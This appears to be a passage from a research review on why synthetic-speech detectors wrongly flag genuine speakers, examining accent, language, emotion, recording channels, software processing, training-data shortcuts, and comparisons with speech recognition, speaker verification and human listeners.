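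Second, the synthetic voices were not clones of the genuine speakers. The researchers used the synthesizers' built-in voices where available and otherwise conditioned the synthesizers on ten speakers from VCTK, a British corpus. LibriSpeech readers mostly have American accents, and British and American English differ a great deal in their diphthongs. Some of the difference between "genuine" and "synthetic" vowels could therefore be a difference in accent, and a detector trained on such pairs could learn to treat an accent as a sign of synthesis. Comparing each speaker with their own clone, as the forensic vowel study did, avoids this.

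### Pitch and tone

Pitch is how fast the vocal folds vibrate. Speakers raise and lower it to mark questions, emphasis and the ends of phrases, and the range they use varies with language and habit. Second-language speakers often use a narrower range than native speakers, particularly when reading aloud.

Flat pitch used to be a good sign of synthetic speech. *Audio Deepfake Detection Based on a Combination of F0 Information* (2022) describes the pitch of synthetic speech as "still too average". The 23-generator test suggests that this has mostly changed, but detectors trained on older fakes, such as those from ASVspoof 2019, may still associate narrow pitch with synthesis. If so, they could wrongly flag people who read English carefully and evenly.

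A vowel usually starts at a slightly higher pitch after *p* than after *b*, because the larynx behaves differently for the two consonants. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a study that tested whether neural synthesizers reproduce this effect and proposed using its absence to detect synthetic speech. The size of the effect differs between languages, so a genuine speaker with a different first language could also show a small effect.

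In tone languages, pitch distinguishes words. The Mandarin syllable *ma* can mean "mother" with a high level pitch and "horse" with a low dipping one. Each syllable needs its own pitch contour, and neighbouring syllables alter each other's contours, so a synthesizer can make mistakes in many more places than in English. A detector trained on English has no examples of such contours in genuine speech and might mistake them for synthesis errors. No test seems to separate the effect of tone from that of a language's other features, but tone alone is clearly not enough to trigger a flag, since the commercial detector ARCAS 290M flagged very few of the genuine Chinese clips in SpeechFake.

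### Rhythm, pauses and wording

English speakers lengthen stressed syllables and shorten the ones between them. Syllables are more equal in length in Spanish and Hindi, and in the English of many Indian and Singaporean speakers. A synthesizer that learns to predict the average length of each sound may also produce speech that is too evenly timed, which would make it resemble the speech of these groups. This explanation is only plausible, since none of the studies above isolates rhythm.

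There is a little more evidence that pauses could mislead a detector. People breathe in between phrases, and synthesizers have tended to leave out the breath or pause in strange places. Second-language speakers also pause mid-phrase while they search for a word, and people who stutter may stop in the middle of a word. Chhibber and colleagues describe research in which people labelled breaths, unnatural pauses and odd pitch by hand. A causal analysis of those labels found that pitch and audio quality mattered most, which suggests that pauses are a weaker cue. Nguyen, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *What You Read Isn't What You Hear* that wording alone can also change a detector's score, but they did not test genuine speech from non-native speakers.

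### Changes of emotion in genuine speech

The most direct evidence that a way of speaking can raise wrongful flags concerns emotion. In *Too Emotional to Be Fake?*, Chen and Koppisetti (2026) compared clips in which the speaker's emotion stays the same with clips in which it changes, such as from calm to angry. They tested seven detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019. They set each detector's threshold at the equal error rate on the steady clips and used the same threshold on the clips with changing emotion.

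The table shows rates of wrongful flags for two of the four collections of genuine speech. Each rate for changing clips is the equal error rate on steady clips plus the change reported in the paper. IEMOCAP contains conversations between two people, and OMG-Emotion contains monologues from online videos.

| Detector | IEMOCAP, steady | IEMOCAP, changing | OMG-Emotion, steady | OMG-Emotion, changing |
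|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 53.2% | 77.6% | 32.7% | 31.8% |
| RawNet2 | 60.5% | 79.1% | 31.8% | 28.6% |
| Alethia | 63.4% | 79.8% | 36.4% | 42.3% |
| SLIM | 85.1% | 89.1% | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| ProsDD | 59.4% | 55.2% | 54.5% | 48.6% |
| XLS-R-Mamba | 59.0% | 48.9% | 38.7% | 37.8% |
| XLS-R-SLS | 48.6% | 36.1% | 35.9% | 34.5% |

When the emotion changed within a clip, AASIST flagged 24.4 percentage points more of the genuine IEMOCAP clips, while XLS-R-SLS flagged 12.5 points fewer. These effects are large, but six of the seven detectors did worse than chance on this collection. Each IEMOCAP clip also joins two separate stretches of one person's speech. Chen and Koppisetti found that the joins raised some detectors' scores, though by similar amounts for steady and changing clips. On OMG-Emotion, where the clips are continuous, a change in emotion slightly lowered the rate of wrongful flags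 for six detectors and raised it for one. The effect on synthetic speech was larger there, and all seven detectors missed more fakes when the emotion changed.

AASIST and RawNet2 gave genuine speech higher scores particularly when the speaker became more agitated. Agitated speech is usually louder and higher, with wider swings in pitch. A language or accent with wide pitch swings might also raise those two detectors' scores, but Chen and Koppisetti didn't study accents. Scores from the two detectors built on XLS-R moved the other way on IEMOCAP, so the same speaker could be at more risk with one detector and less with another.

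### Can a strong accent be a sign of a human?

If synthesizers tend to produce a standard accent whoever they imitate, a strong regional accent is evidence of a human speaker rather than of a machine's mistake. The people at risk of being wrongly flagged would then be those who sound most like the synthesizer's default voice, such as trained announcers.

The evidence that cloning flattens accents comes from listeners. In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech and Their Voice Clones*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used three commercial tools to clone the voices of 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents. For two of the tools, the 67 listeners, none from the accented speakers' dialect region, rated the accented speakers' clones as less like the originals than the standard speakers' clones were. For the third, ElevenLabs, there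 was no reliable difference. Listeners also found clones easier to understand than the originals, and the gain was larger for accented speakers. Both results are what one would expect if the tools moved accented speech toward the standard.

The gain in clarity could have another explanation, because the accented recordings came from conversations and the standard ones from a collection built for training synthesizers. A clone reading a transcript of a conversation would probably be clearer than the conversation, whatever the accent. The study tested no detectors, so it doesn't show that any detector uses flattening as a cue. FairSSD offers some evidence against detectors using that cue, since its one usable detector flagged South Asian speakers more often than American or British ones.

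In Brazilian Portuguese, synthetic voices blend accents rather than standardise them. The entropy results of Leite and colleagues imply that a synthetic voice switches between pronunciations of *r* at the end of a syllable more often than a human speaker in about 92% of synthetic–human pairings, and between pronunciations of *t* and *d* in about 94%. These shares are calculated from the paper's effect sizes and assume no ties. A strong and consistent accent looks human on this measure. Besides people with blended regional accents, second-language speakers whose pronunciation varies from word to word could be at risk of being flagged.

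*Phoneme-Level Feature Discrepancies* (2025) also describes a detector that looks for inconsistencies between the speech sounds in a recording. This could be a problem for accented speakers, whose genuine recordings varied more according to one of the five speaker-recognition models used in the Mandarin study. In that model, the average distance between two genuine stretches of the same person's speech was 0.42 for accented speakers and 0.34 for standard ones, although conversation may vary more than reading in any accent.

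Flattening is also a weaker cue when the synthesizer is imitating a real person. Leite and colleagues' consonant features had an equal error rate of 3.3% on the stock and cloned synthetic voices in their own collection, but 15.1% and 37.3% on two datasets made up only of voice clones. Their explanation is that a clone can follow its target's accent, which leaves fewer inconsistencies to find. If they are right, a strong accent is weak evidence that a call to a bank is genuine, because a fraudster would be cloning a particular customer.

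The method also needs many recordings of each speaker. Accuracy barely improved until the researchers had about ten, and they used 50. When the reference contained only human voices, the versions that can score a new speaker had AUCs of 0.72 and 0.74. This means that in roughly a quarter of comparisons between a genuine speaker and a synthetic voice, the genuine speaker looked more unusual.

A University of York project may give a cleaner comparison. *Forensic phonetic methods in authentic and synthetic sample comparison*, by Wormald, Gibb-Reid and Hughes, describes recordings of 16 people, four each with southern standard British, Yorkshire, Scottish and Hong Kong accents, and ElevenLabs clones of every voice. By comparing the clones with the same speakers' real recordings, the researchers can check which features of each accent the clones reproduce. They have not yet reported results.

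## How much of the gap comes from training data and recording conditions?

Recording conditions probably account for a large part of the wrongful flags, though nobody has measured their share directly. People with different accents also tend to use different phones, rooms and software, which can all change a detector's score. In FairSSD, moving from studio recordings to volunteers' home recordings seems to have raised wrongful flags for every accent. No published study seems to have compared accents on the same equipment, so we don't know how much of the extra risk for South Asian speakers comes from pronunciation.

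### Who speaks in the training data?

Most speakers in ASVspoof 2019 are probably not American, contrary to what Yadav and colleagues suggest about training data, because all its genuine speech comes from the VCTK collection. Yamagishi, Veaux and MacDonald (*cstr-vctk*) describe 110 speakers of English with various accents, who each read about 400 sentences, mostly from a Glasgow newspaper. They all recorded in the same echo-absorbing room at the University of Edinburgh with the same microphones. The corpus's speaker list has roughly 60 people from the United Kingdom, about 20 Americans, about eight Canadians, three Indians and two Australians.

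Wrongful flag rates don't follow these numbers. Wav2Vec2-AASIST, the one usable detector in FairSSD, wrongly flagged Canadian women least often of the five female groups, and British women more often than American women. LibriSpeech, the other collection FairSSD names, can't explain the results either, because none of the six detectors seems to have been trained on it. Wav2Vec2-AASIST starts from XLS-R, PS3DT was pretrained on AudioSet (a collection of everyday sounds), and the other four had no pretraining.

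A shortage of training examples could still matter for the rarest accents. The training set described in *ASVspoof 2019: A large-scale public database of synthesized, converted and replayed speech* (Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2019) includes only 20 of the 107 VCTK speakers, with an average of 129 genuine clips each. If the organisers had picked those 20 at random, there would be a 53% chance that they included none of the three Indian speakers. But by the same argument, Australians should also be flagged often, and Wav2Vec2-AASIST flagged Australian men less often than any other group of men.

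VCTK's speakers are also young. The ten profiled in *Voice Imitating Text-to-Speech Neural Networks* (2018) were 19 to 24 years old, and a partial copy of the corpus on Hugging Face lists ages from 19 to 38. But in FairSSD, Wav2Vec2-AASIST flagged American women in their 60s less often than any younger group of American women. If unfamiliar ages caused wrongful flags, people in their 60s should have had the highest rates.

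ASVspoof 5 replaced VCTK with audiobook readings by many more people, who recorded themselves on their own equipment. The recordings cover a much wider range of rooms and microphones, but they are all in English. Zhu and colleagues list the set as having no accent coverage, and they describe deepfake datasets in general as dominated by American- and British-accented English.

### How a detector learns a shortcut

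A microphone in a real room always picks up some noise, so even the pauses in a genuine recording contain faint sound. A speech synthesizer can output exact zeros instead, which engineers call digital silence. A training set might contain digital silence in most of its synthetic clips and in none of its genuine ones.

Training adjusts the network to reduce the penalty described in the first section. The size of the adjustment for each clip depends on $p-y$, the gap between the detector's probability that the clip is synthetic and the correct label. At the start, $p$ is around 0.5 for every clip, so the gap is about 0.5 in either direction. The network learns to use exact zeros first because they are much easier to detect than a subtle flaw in a vowel. Once this cue brings $p$ to 0.99 for synthetic clips and 0.01 for genuine ones, the gap is only 0.01, a fiftieth of what it was. The adjustments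 become tiny, and the network may learn little about speech itself.

Treating exact zeros between words as a sign of synthetic speech works on test clips from the same studio as the training clips. It fails when a real caller's phone or meeting software mutes the line between words to suppress noise, because the muted stretches can also be exact zeros. The detector would then flag a genuine caller, whatever their accent.

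The review *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) reports that detectors rely on silence. According to the review, Hua and colleagues trimmed the silence from their training clips in 2024, which made their detector more robust and gave it one of the best results on ASVspoof 2019. The review also describes an attack called Malafide, which removes the traces of a particular synthesizer with a filter that acts much like a different phone line. These experiments concern synthetic speech that detectors miss, but if a filter can make synthetic speech look genuine, an unfamiliar phone line could plausibly make genuine speech look synthetic.

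A detector can learn a shortcut about language in the same way. MLAAD, the multilingual test set, has no genuine speech. If an engineer adds it to the training data without genuine recordings in the same languages, every example in some languages will be fake, and the detector could learn to treat those languages as signs of synthesis. The effect could be the opposite for accents. *Scalable Controllable Accented TTS* (2025) observes that synthesizers tend to produce American and British accents, so other accents may appear mostly in genuine clips.

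### Genuine speech from an unfamiliar collection

A change of recordings can cause wrongful flags even when the language stays the same. The clearest demonstration is in *What Counts as Real?* (Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues, 2026). The researchers paired 2,575 English audiobook clips with synthetic versions of the same sentences in the same readers' voices, then used these clips to continue training DF-Arena 1B, a strong public detector built on a larger version of XLS-R. The detector reached about 99% accuracy on held-out clips from the same collection.

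The detector accepted about three of 4,000 clips of human speech from ASVspoof 5 as genuine. Half of the clips had been through software that changes voice quality, but the detector also flagged nearly all of the half without this processing. ASVspoof 5 and the comparison collection both consist of English audiobook readings, so a difference in accent or language is an unlikely cause. A more plausible cause is the compression and other distortions that ASVspoof 5 adds to both genuine and synthetic speech.

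The researchers froze the pretrained network and retrained only the last block of the classifier and its output layer. Retraining even this small part produced a rule that failed on nearly every new recording. Adding ASVspoof 5 clips to the training data cut the rate of wrongful flags on that dataset from 99.9% to 25%.

Other results on real-world audio mostly combine false alarms with missed fakes. Zhu and colleagues found that W2V-AASIST's accuracy fell to near chance on SpoofCeleb, a dataset of English speech collected outside the studio, and to 26% on SRC4VC, a Japanese dataset. They suggest that what the detector learned doesn't carry over to unrelated languages. But they list both datasets among only three speech datasets recorded in real-world conditions, so the drop on Japanese could come from the recordings, the language or both.

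Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025), in *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, reanalysed results for a detector built on XLS-R. They calculated the equal error rate for every pairing of nine collections of genuine speech with more than 160 sets of fakes. The rates were highest for meetings, interviews and social media clips, and lowest for read speech.

Every genuine collection was compared with the same fakes, so genuine conversations must have scored closer to the fakes than genuine reading did. A single threshold would therefore probably flag genuine conversations more often than genuine reading. But Berisha and colleagues don't count wrongful flags, and some of their categories contain only one collection. "Social media" is just In-the-Wild, and "news and broadcast-style" speech is just VCTK, which may look easy partly because many detectors were trained on it.

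### Accent or recording?

Comparing FairSSD's results on ASVspoof's studio recordings and on Common Voice gives a rough idea of how much the recordings matter. At the balanced threshold, Wav2Vec2-AASIST wrongly flagged 0.23% of ASVspoof's genuine clips, or about 17 of 7,355. The 7,355 clips come from 67 VCTK speakers with a range of accents, all recorded in the same room as the training speakers. If a tenth of the clips were in one accent, that accent's false-flag rate would be at most 2.3%, even if it accounted for all 17 errors.

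On Common Voice, the same detector at the same threshold flagged 27% to 29% of clips from Americans and 27% to 34% from British speakers. Both accents are well represented in VCTK, so accent is unlikely to explain the increase. Volunteers recorded the clips on their own devices, and Common Voice distributes them as MP3 files, which discard some of the sound.

The rates also allow a rough split of the total shift. If scores follow normal curves with equal spread, genuine scores shifted by about 2 standard deviations between the VCTK studio recordings and the Common Voice group with the lowest rate, for both women and men. Scores shifted a further 1.4 for South Asian women and 0.9 for South Asian men. So about 60% to 70% of the total shift for South Asian speakers was common to every group. The rest could come from accent or from other differences between South Asian volunteers and the others,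 such as phones and background noise.

Errors in the accent labels could also affect the measured gap. Common Voice volunteers choose their own labels, and *Scalable Controllable Accented TTS* warns that some non-native speakers label their accents as mainstream ones such as American. If detectors flag non-native speakers more often, these errors would raise the false-flag rate for the "US" group and make the gap look smaller than it is.

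Accent and recording equipment vary together in many other speech collections. *Analyzing the Impact of Accent on English Speech* (2025) compares four native speakers recorded at a sampling rate of 16,000 Hz with 24 non-native speakers recorded at 44,100 Hz. A program could tell the two groups apart by sampling rate alone. Converting all the files to the same rate would remove that difference, but not differences between rooms or microphones.

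An experiment to separate the two effects would record speakers of several accents through each of several channels, such as a studio microphone, a cheap phone and a compressed internet call. The score of a genuine clip could then be modelled as

$$s=\mu+a_i+c_j+(ac)_{ij}+u_k+\varepsilon$$

where $\mu$ is the average score, $a_i$ is the effect of accent $i$, $c_j$ is the effect of channel $j$, $(ac)_{ij}$ is any extra effect of that accent on that channel, $u_k$ is the effect of the individual speaker and $\varepsilon$ is the variation between one speaker's clips. If South Asian speakers were still flagged more often within every channel, the equipment couldn't be the explanation. If the gap appeared only on compressed calls, the cause would be the combination. The threshold would have to be the same throughout, and set in advance.

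Having each person speak in two accents would be even better, because it would remove $u_k$ from the comparison. *MacST* (2024) points out that in existing collections where native and non-native speakers read the same sentences, each speaker has only one accent.

No published study seems to have run this experiment on synthetic speech detectors. For languages, the test on European Parliament speakers came closest, because all the recordings came from one institution. For accents, researchers working on other speech programs have gathered suitable material:

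| Collection | Genuine speech | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| VCTK | At least ten accents, one room, identical microphones | Many detectors learned from it; very few speakers of some accents |
| *The Accented English Speech Recognition Challenge 2020* (2021) | English from ten countries, recorded on phones in quiet rooms, with the device noted | People in different countries may use different phones |
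| *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) | Twelve accents, including Indian, South African and African American | 10 to 16 speakers per accent |
| *Study on the Fairness of Speaker Verification Systems on Underrepresented Accents* (2022) | Celebrities' English, without the noisiest clips | Men only; 17 to 19 speakers per accent |

The celebrity collection leaves out noisy clips so that an effect of audio quality isn't mistaken for an effect of accent. It was used to test programs that recognise who is speaking, but the same precaution would work for detectors.

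Most of these collections have too few speakers to show anything but a large gap. If the rate of wrongful flags varied between speakers with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the difference between two accents with ten speakers each would have a standard error of about 9 points, so a real gap of 10 points would often go unnoticed. With 100 speakers per accent, the standard error would fall to about 3 points.

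### Genuine speech that software has changed

Detectors seem especially likely to flag recordings that have passed through software that rebuilds the sound. W2V-AASIST's 82% rate of wrongful flags, mentioned in the first section, comes from speech that Zhu and colleagues cleaned with five modern noise-removal programs. They don't compare this with the rate for the same recordings before cleaning, so some of the flags may have had other causes.

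Many synthesizers finish with a vocoder, a program that turns a compact description of speech into a sound wave. Zhu and colleagues also tested W2V-AASIST on human recordings that researchers had converted into such a description and back, without changing the words or the speaker. They counted "real" as the correct answer, and the detector gave it for only 2% of the clips in one collection and 10% in another. Zhu and colleagues conclude that detectors probably use traces of the vocoder as a shortcut.

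Some developers deliberately train detectors to classify genuine speech as fake if it has passed through a vocoder. The detector that Berisha and colleagues analysed was trained partly on such recordings. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work found these harder examples improved performance, but they argue that training on them will also increase wrongful flags when real speech passes through harmless software.

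Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues tested whether more training data solves the problem. They used Sidon, a program that restores poor recordings, and another program that makes a voice breathier or creakier while trying to keep the speaker the same. The table shows the average wrongful-flag rates for the two-class version of DF-Arena over five training runs.

| Further training data | Genuine-source clips from ASVspoof 5 | Genuine clips restored with Sidon |
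|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, with and without changed voice quality | 99.9% | 88.2% |
| The same, plus ASVspoof 5 | 25.0% | 88.2% |
| The same, plus clips restored with Sidon | 19.2% | 12.0% |

Training the detector on genuine recordings with altered voice quality did not reduce how often it wrongly flagged restored speech, even though restoration also alters genuine recordings. The rate fell only when the researchers added clips restored with Sidon itself, and the detector still flagged about one in eight restored clips. A detector might therefore need examples from each new restoration program before it stops flagging people who use that program.

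The threshold explains part of this. With the first training set, the equal error rate on the restored clips was 17.1%, far below the 88.2% rate of wrongful flags. The choice of classifier also mattered. A simpler network that combined features from three pretrained models flagged 21.2% of the restored genuine clips without having been trained on any such clips, though it flagged 93.8% of the genuine-source clips from ASVspoof 5.

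The researchers also trained a version that separately classifies whether a clip came from a human and whether software had altered it. On ASVspoof 5, it labelled all 2,000 altered human clips as altered, but misattributed 683 of them (34%) to a synthesizer, compared with 106 of 2,000 unaltered human clips (5%). Smaller edits had less effect on the two-class version. Replacing a tenth of the speech in a genuine clip with altered speech raised the probability of "synthetic" by 0.3 percentage points on average, and replacing half raised it by about 9.

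No published test seems to cover accent-conversion software, which changes a person's pronunciation while trying to keep their voice, or tools that make impaired speech clearer. Both usually generate a new sound wave, so the vocoder results suggest that detectors would flag many of their users. People with strong accents or speech impairments are the most likely to use these tools, so even a detector that treated all accents equally could flag these groups more often.

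Whether such a flag is wrong depends on what the person using the detector wants to know. A caller who speaks through noise-removal software has said every word, so calling the recording synthetic is a mistake. With accent conversion, the words and the speaker are real, but the sound comes from a program much like the voice converters that detectors are built to catch. When someone who cannot speak types sentences for a synthetic copy of their own voice, the detector is right to label the speech synthetic, even though nobody is being impersonated. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues therefore argue for reporting the source of the speech separately from whether it was processed.

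### Why pretraining on many languages helps

XLS-R learns by predicting hidden stretches of audio from the surrounding sound. Because it does this for 128 languages, it has to represent tones, consonants and rhythms that English lacks. A classifier built on XLS-R and trained on a few thousand English clips is therefore less likely to misclassify genuine speech in another language as synthetic. This fits the low error rates that Huang and colleagues found for languages missing from their detector's labelled training data.

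Part of the benefit of pretraining may come from the variety of recordings. In FairSSD, all four detectors without pretraining flagged at least 80% of the clips in every accent group. The two pretrained detectors, Wav2Vec2-AASIST and PS3DT, each flagged less than half of the clips in its best group, and PS3DT was pretrained on general sounds rather than many languages. But pretraining doesn't teach a network which recordings are genuine, and DF-Arena's collapse on ASVspoof 5 shows that a detector can still learn from the labelled clips to accept only one kind of recording.

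### Can a training set cover everyone?

Berisha and colleagues argue that no training set can cover all the conditions a detector will meet. Speech varies by device, environment, transmission method, platform processing, speaking style, language, accent and the tool used to make fakes. If each combination needs $n$ clips, the total is

$$n\prod_{i=1}^{8}m_i$$

where $m_1$ to $m_8$ are the numbers of options for these eight factors, in the order listed above. Adding one new phone or app multiplies with everything else. Berisha and colleagues call the growing shortfall "coverage debt". They add that some combinations, such as rare dialects, are difficult to collect at all, and that attackers will look for the ones a detector handles worst.

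Wrongful flags involve only genuine speech, so the synthesis tool is no longer a factor. With 10 devices, 5 environments, 10 transmission methods, 5 kinds of platform processing, 5 speaking styles, and 50 languages with 10 accents each, there are still 6.25 million combinations. A hundred four-second clips of each would total about 690,000 hours, more than the 436,000 hours of unlabelled speech used to train XLS-R.

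This argument is weakest in assuming that a detector must learn each combination separately. If each factor added a fixed amount to a detector's score, the detector would need to learn only 95 effects in this example (10 + 5 + 10 + 5 + 5 + 50 + 10). Huang and colleagues' results suggest that a good deal of what a detector learns carries over between languages. W2V-AASIST also performed well under telephone distortion in ASVspoof 2021, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to artificial distortions added during training. But training on altered voice quality did not protect restored speech. Berisha and colleagues respond that speech recognition can rely on structure that all human speech shares, whereas a detector relies on small leftover differences between real and synthetic speech, which vary from one condition to the next.

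They also argue that more data can't remove every error. As synthesizers improve, some genuine and synthetic recordings will become impossible to tell apart, particularly over noisy or compressed lines. Catching the better fakes would then require a lower threshold, and the extra wrongful flags would first affect speakers whose genuine recordings already scored closest to it.

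## Do other speech systems and human listeners show the same unevenness?

Speech recognition, speaker verification and audio language models all perform unevenly across accents or languages, and they usually do worse for speakers who are underrepresented in the training data. Human listeners often mistake genuine speech for synthetic speech, but the Americans in a 2024 study tended to take a strong accent as a sign that the speaker was human. No published study seems to have counted how often listeners wrongly flag speakers of each accent.

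### Speech recognition

Programs that turn speech into text have the longest record of uneven errors. Researchers usually measure them by the word error rate

$$\mathrm{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of words that the program substitutes, leaves out and wrongly inserts, and $N$ is the number of words the person said.

Koenecke and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, ran interviews with Black and white Americans through five commercial programs. The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. The gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, so differences in vocabulary or grammar couldn't explain it. The researchers traced it to the acoustic model, the part of the program that links sounds to words, and recommended training on more African American speech.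 Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) reported that major systems still made far more errors for Black speakers than for white speakers. Some employers use such programs to transcribe and score job interviews.

*Investigating Accent Bias in AI Intelligibility of L2 English Accents*, a 2026 article in TESOL Quarterly, compares human raters with Siri and Google Assistant on second-language English speech. The assistants' transcription accuracy varied with the speaker's first language, while the human raters showed no such bias. One of the three data sets has only 12 speakers for four accents (Chinese, Indian, Spanish and South African English), so a single unclear speaker could change the result for an accent.

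Speech collected for this research could also be used to test detectors. Koenecke and colleagues used only genuine speech, so anyone could run a detector on such interviews and count the false flags. That would give a first figure for African American English, but the Black and white speakers came from different interview projects, so any gap between them might again come from the recordings.

### Speaker verification

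A speaker verification system checks whether a caller is a particular customer by comparing the call with a recording the customer made earlier. It accepts the caller if the two are similar enough. A false rejection, in which the system turns away the real customer, corresponds to a wrongful flag.

Hutiri and Ding (2022), in *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition*, studied the VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge, a public competition that uses celebrities' speech from online videos. They found bias at every stage of development, from collecting the data to setting the system up for use. Women and people from outside the United States fared worst.

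*Study on the Fairness of Speaker Verification Systems on Underrepresented Accents*, also from 2022, found that the systems separated matching from non-matching voices reasonably well in every accent group. But calibration was much worse for some accents that were rare in the training data, so a common threshold no longer suited the scores. Balancing the training data reduced the problem. The larger VeriSpoof detector had the same problem with Russian.

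Verification has an advantage over detection because the customer has the same accent in both recordings, so much of the accent's effect should cancel out. A detector usually has no earlier recording to compare. Warren, Tucker and colleagues make the same distinction for people in *Better Be Computer or I'm Dumb* (2024), noting that call-centre staff rarely know the caller's voice and so have to judge from the sound alone.

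A bank that uses both systems also adds their errors together. If verification wrongly rejects a share $a$ of a group's callers, the detector flags a share $b$, and the two err independently, then the share that fails at least one check is

$$1-(1-a)(1-b)$$

With invented failure rates of 2% and 3% for the two systems, about 5% of callers would fail at least one. In a group with rates of 5% and 15%, about 19% would. The totals would be lower if the two systems tended to fail on the same people, for example because of a poor phone line.

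### Audio language models

Audio language models answer questions about a recording or respond to it directly, so their errors can be errors of judgement rather than transcription. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports on a University of Washington study of models from Google and OpenAI in interviews and tests. The models gave Chinese and Nigerian speakers lower scores than American and British speakers, although all of them read from the same script. The content of the answers therefore can't explain the gap, but differences in microphones or rooms could, unless the recordings matched in those respects too.

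*VIBE* (2026) measured how much models' open-ended replies to recordings of real people changed with the speaker's accent. It used one collection in which everyone reads the same paragraph and another, L2-ARCTIC, in which 24 people read many different sentences. The models ranked similarly from least to most biased on both (a rank correlation of 0.76). Of the five tasks on L2-ARCTIC, reviewing job candidates showed the smallest accent effect, with a bias score of 1.97 compared with 8.25 for giving advice.

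This result and the University of Washington result could both be true, because the two studies measured different things. A model could write very similar reviews for everybody and still score the same speakers a point lower each time, which can be enough to decide who gets an interview.

Language may matter more than accent. The nine models in *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) were fairly robust to the speaker's demographic traits but highly sensitive to the language of the question. In *ACID Test*, Dutta, Jain and colleagues (2026) evaluated 12 models on 1,315 hours of audio and also found large gaps between languages. These results are directly relevant to VeriSpoof, which is built on such a model.

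### Voices that miss their accents

Voice generators also reproduce some accents less recognisably than others. *It’s not a representation of me* (2025) examines commercial voice services through listener surveys and 26 interviews. Listeners recognised the labelled accent of ElevenLabs voices 100% of the time for American voices, 12% for Indian voices, 10% for African voices and 0% for Australian voices.

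In the Mandarin cloning study by Yang and colleagues, though, ElevenLabs was the only one of three tools without a reliable accent gap. So we can't assume that any one company's tool always flattens accents. The result may depend on the language, the version of the tool and whether the voice copies a particular person.

The mislabelled voices are a problem for detectors because an engineer might generate clips in an "Indian" voice to fill a gap in the training data. If the clips don't sound Indian, the detector still has no synthetic examples of the accent, and a test that uses the same clips would measure its performance on the wrong accent.

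### What carries over to detectors

Unevenness in other speech systems tends to follow the training data, and more balanced data usually reduces it. Detectors partly fit this pattern. Training on Spanish data sharply reduced wrongful flags on HABLA, and Fursule and colleagues found that small detectors usually did worse on the sex with less training speech. But the number of speakers of each accent in ASVspoof 2019 did not predict which accents FairSSD's detector flagged.

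A speech recogniser's errors on an accent don't predict the direction of a detector's errors. A recogniser gets more words wrong on an unfamiliar accent, which never helps the speaker. A detector can either flag too much real speech or accept too much synthetic speech, as VeriSpoof and ARCAS 290M respectively did on Russian. A bank therefore can't use a high word error rate for Nigerian English to predict whether its detector will wrongly flag Nigerian callers.

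The consequences of an error also differ, because someone who dictates a message can see and correct a wrong word, while a caller may never learn that a detector flagged the call. Detectors of machine-written text, which are also meant to distinguish human work from machine output, are a closer comparison in this respect.

### Would a human reviewer catch a wrongful flag?

Many proposals for using detectors have a person check the flagged recordings. How much that helps depends on how well people recognise genuine speech, and the most recent evidence is discouraging. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, repeated a 2021 listening study on a larger scale. Players of a game on a public website heard one clip at a time and labelled it real or fake. On average, half of the clips were genuine. The game then showed the right answer and a detector's verdict.

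| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners | 472 | 1,768 |
| Judgements | 14,912 | 35,532 |
| Speech generators | 13 | 138 |
| Genuine clips wrongly called fake | 27.3% | 35.9% |
| Fakes wrongly called genuine | 27.1% | 28.8% |
| Detector's overall accuracy | 95.5% | 94.5% |

Listeners now reject more than a third of genuine clips as fake. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more sceptical of all recordings, not worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech.

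Scepticism alone doesn't fit the figures, though. A listener who simply became readier to say "fake" would also catch more fakes. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate ability from readiness to give a certain answer, measures ability as

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of fakes that listeners catch, $F$ is the share of genuine clips they wrongly flag, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. By this measure, ability fell from 1.21 to 0.92. Had it stayed at 1.21 while wrongful flags rose to 35.9%, listeners would have caught about 80% of the fakes, not 71.2%. So the listeners had also become less able to tell the two kinds of speech apart, probably because the fakes had improved.

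The genuine clips also differed between the two studies. The earlier study used clean studio recordings from ASVspoof 2019. The new one used recordings of an audiobook reader, celebrity clips from the internet and audio from ASVspoof 5, whose organisers deliberately distort some of the clips. Harder recordings may explain part of the rise in wrongful flags. The game's volunteers also skewed young, and their headphones, speakers and browsers varied.

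Native speakers of English had no significant advantage over other listeners in 2026, although they had a clearer one in 2021. This suggests that a bank wouldn't gain much by choosing native speakers as reviewers. The results don't show which callers the reviewers would disbelieve, because Müller and Choong don't break them down by the speaker's accent. All the clips were in English.

Players improved slightly with practice, from 67% correct on their first five clips to 71% after more than 15 rounds, with no further gain after about 20. But they learned the answer after every clip, while a reviewer at a bank often never finds out who was on the line.

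### Detectors and listeners on the same clips

Warren and colleagues provide the best data on how useful a human second opinion is, because they tested listeners and detectors on the same recordings. They recruited 1,212 people in the United States whose first language was English and played each of them 20 clips from one of three collections. Three people judged each clip, and a majority of them wrongly flagged 23% of the genuine clips from WaveFake, which has a single English reader, 15% of those from ASVspoof 2021, and 3% of those from FakeAVCeleb, which has YouTube clips of celebrities.

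For ASVspoof 2021, the paper gives a full breakdown for 1,700 genuine and 1,700 synthetic clips. The detector verdicts are averaged over four detectors that the researchers trained themselves. The last row below is calculated from that breakdown, using a rule that a flag is kept only if the listeners agree with it.

| Who decides | Genuine clips flagged | Fakes missed |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors alone | 28.4% | 16.2% |
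| Listeners alone | 14.6% | 32.5% |
| Detectors, with listeners confirming each flag | 6.4% | 42.5% |

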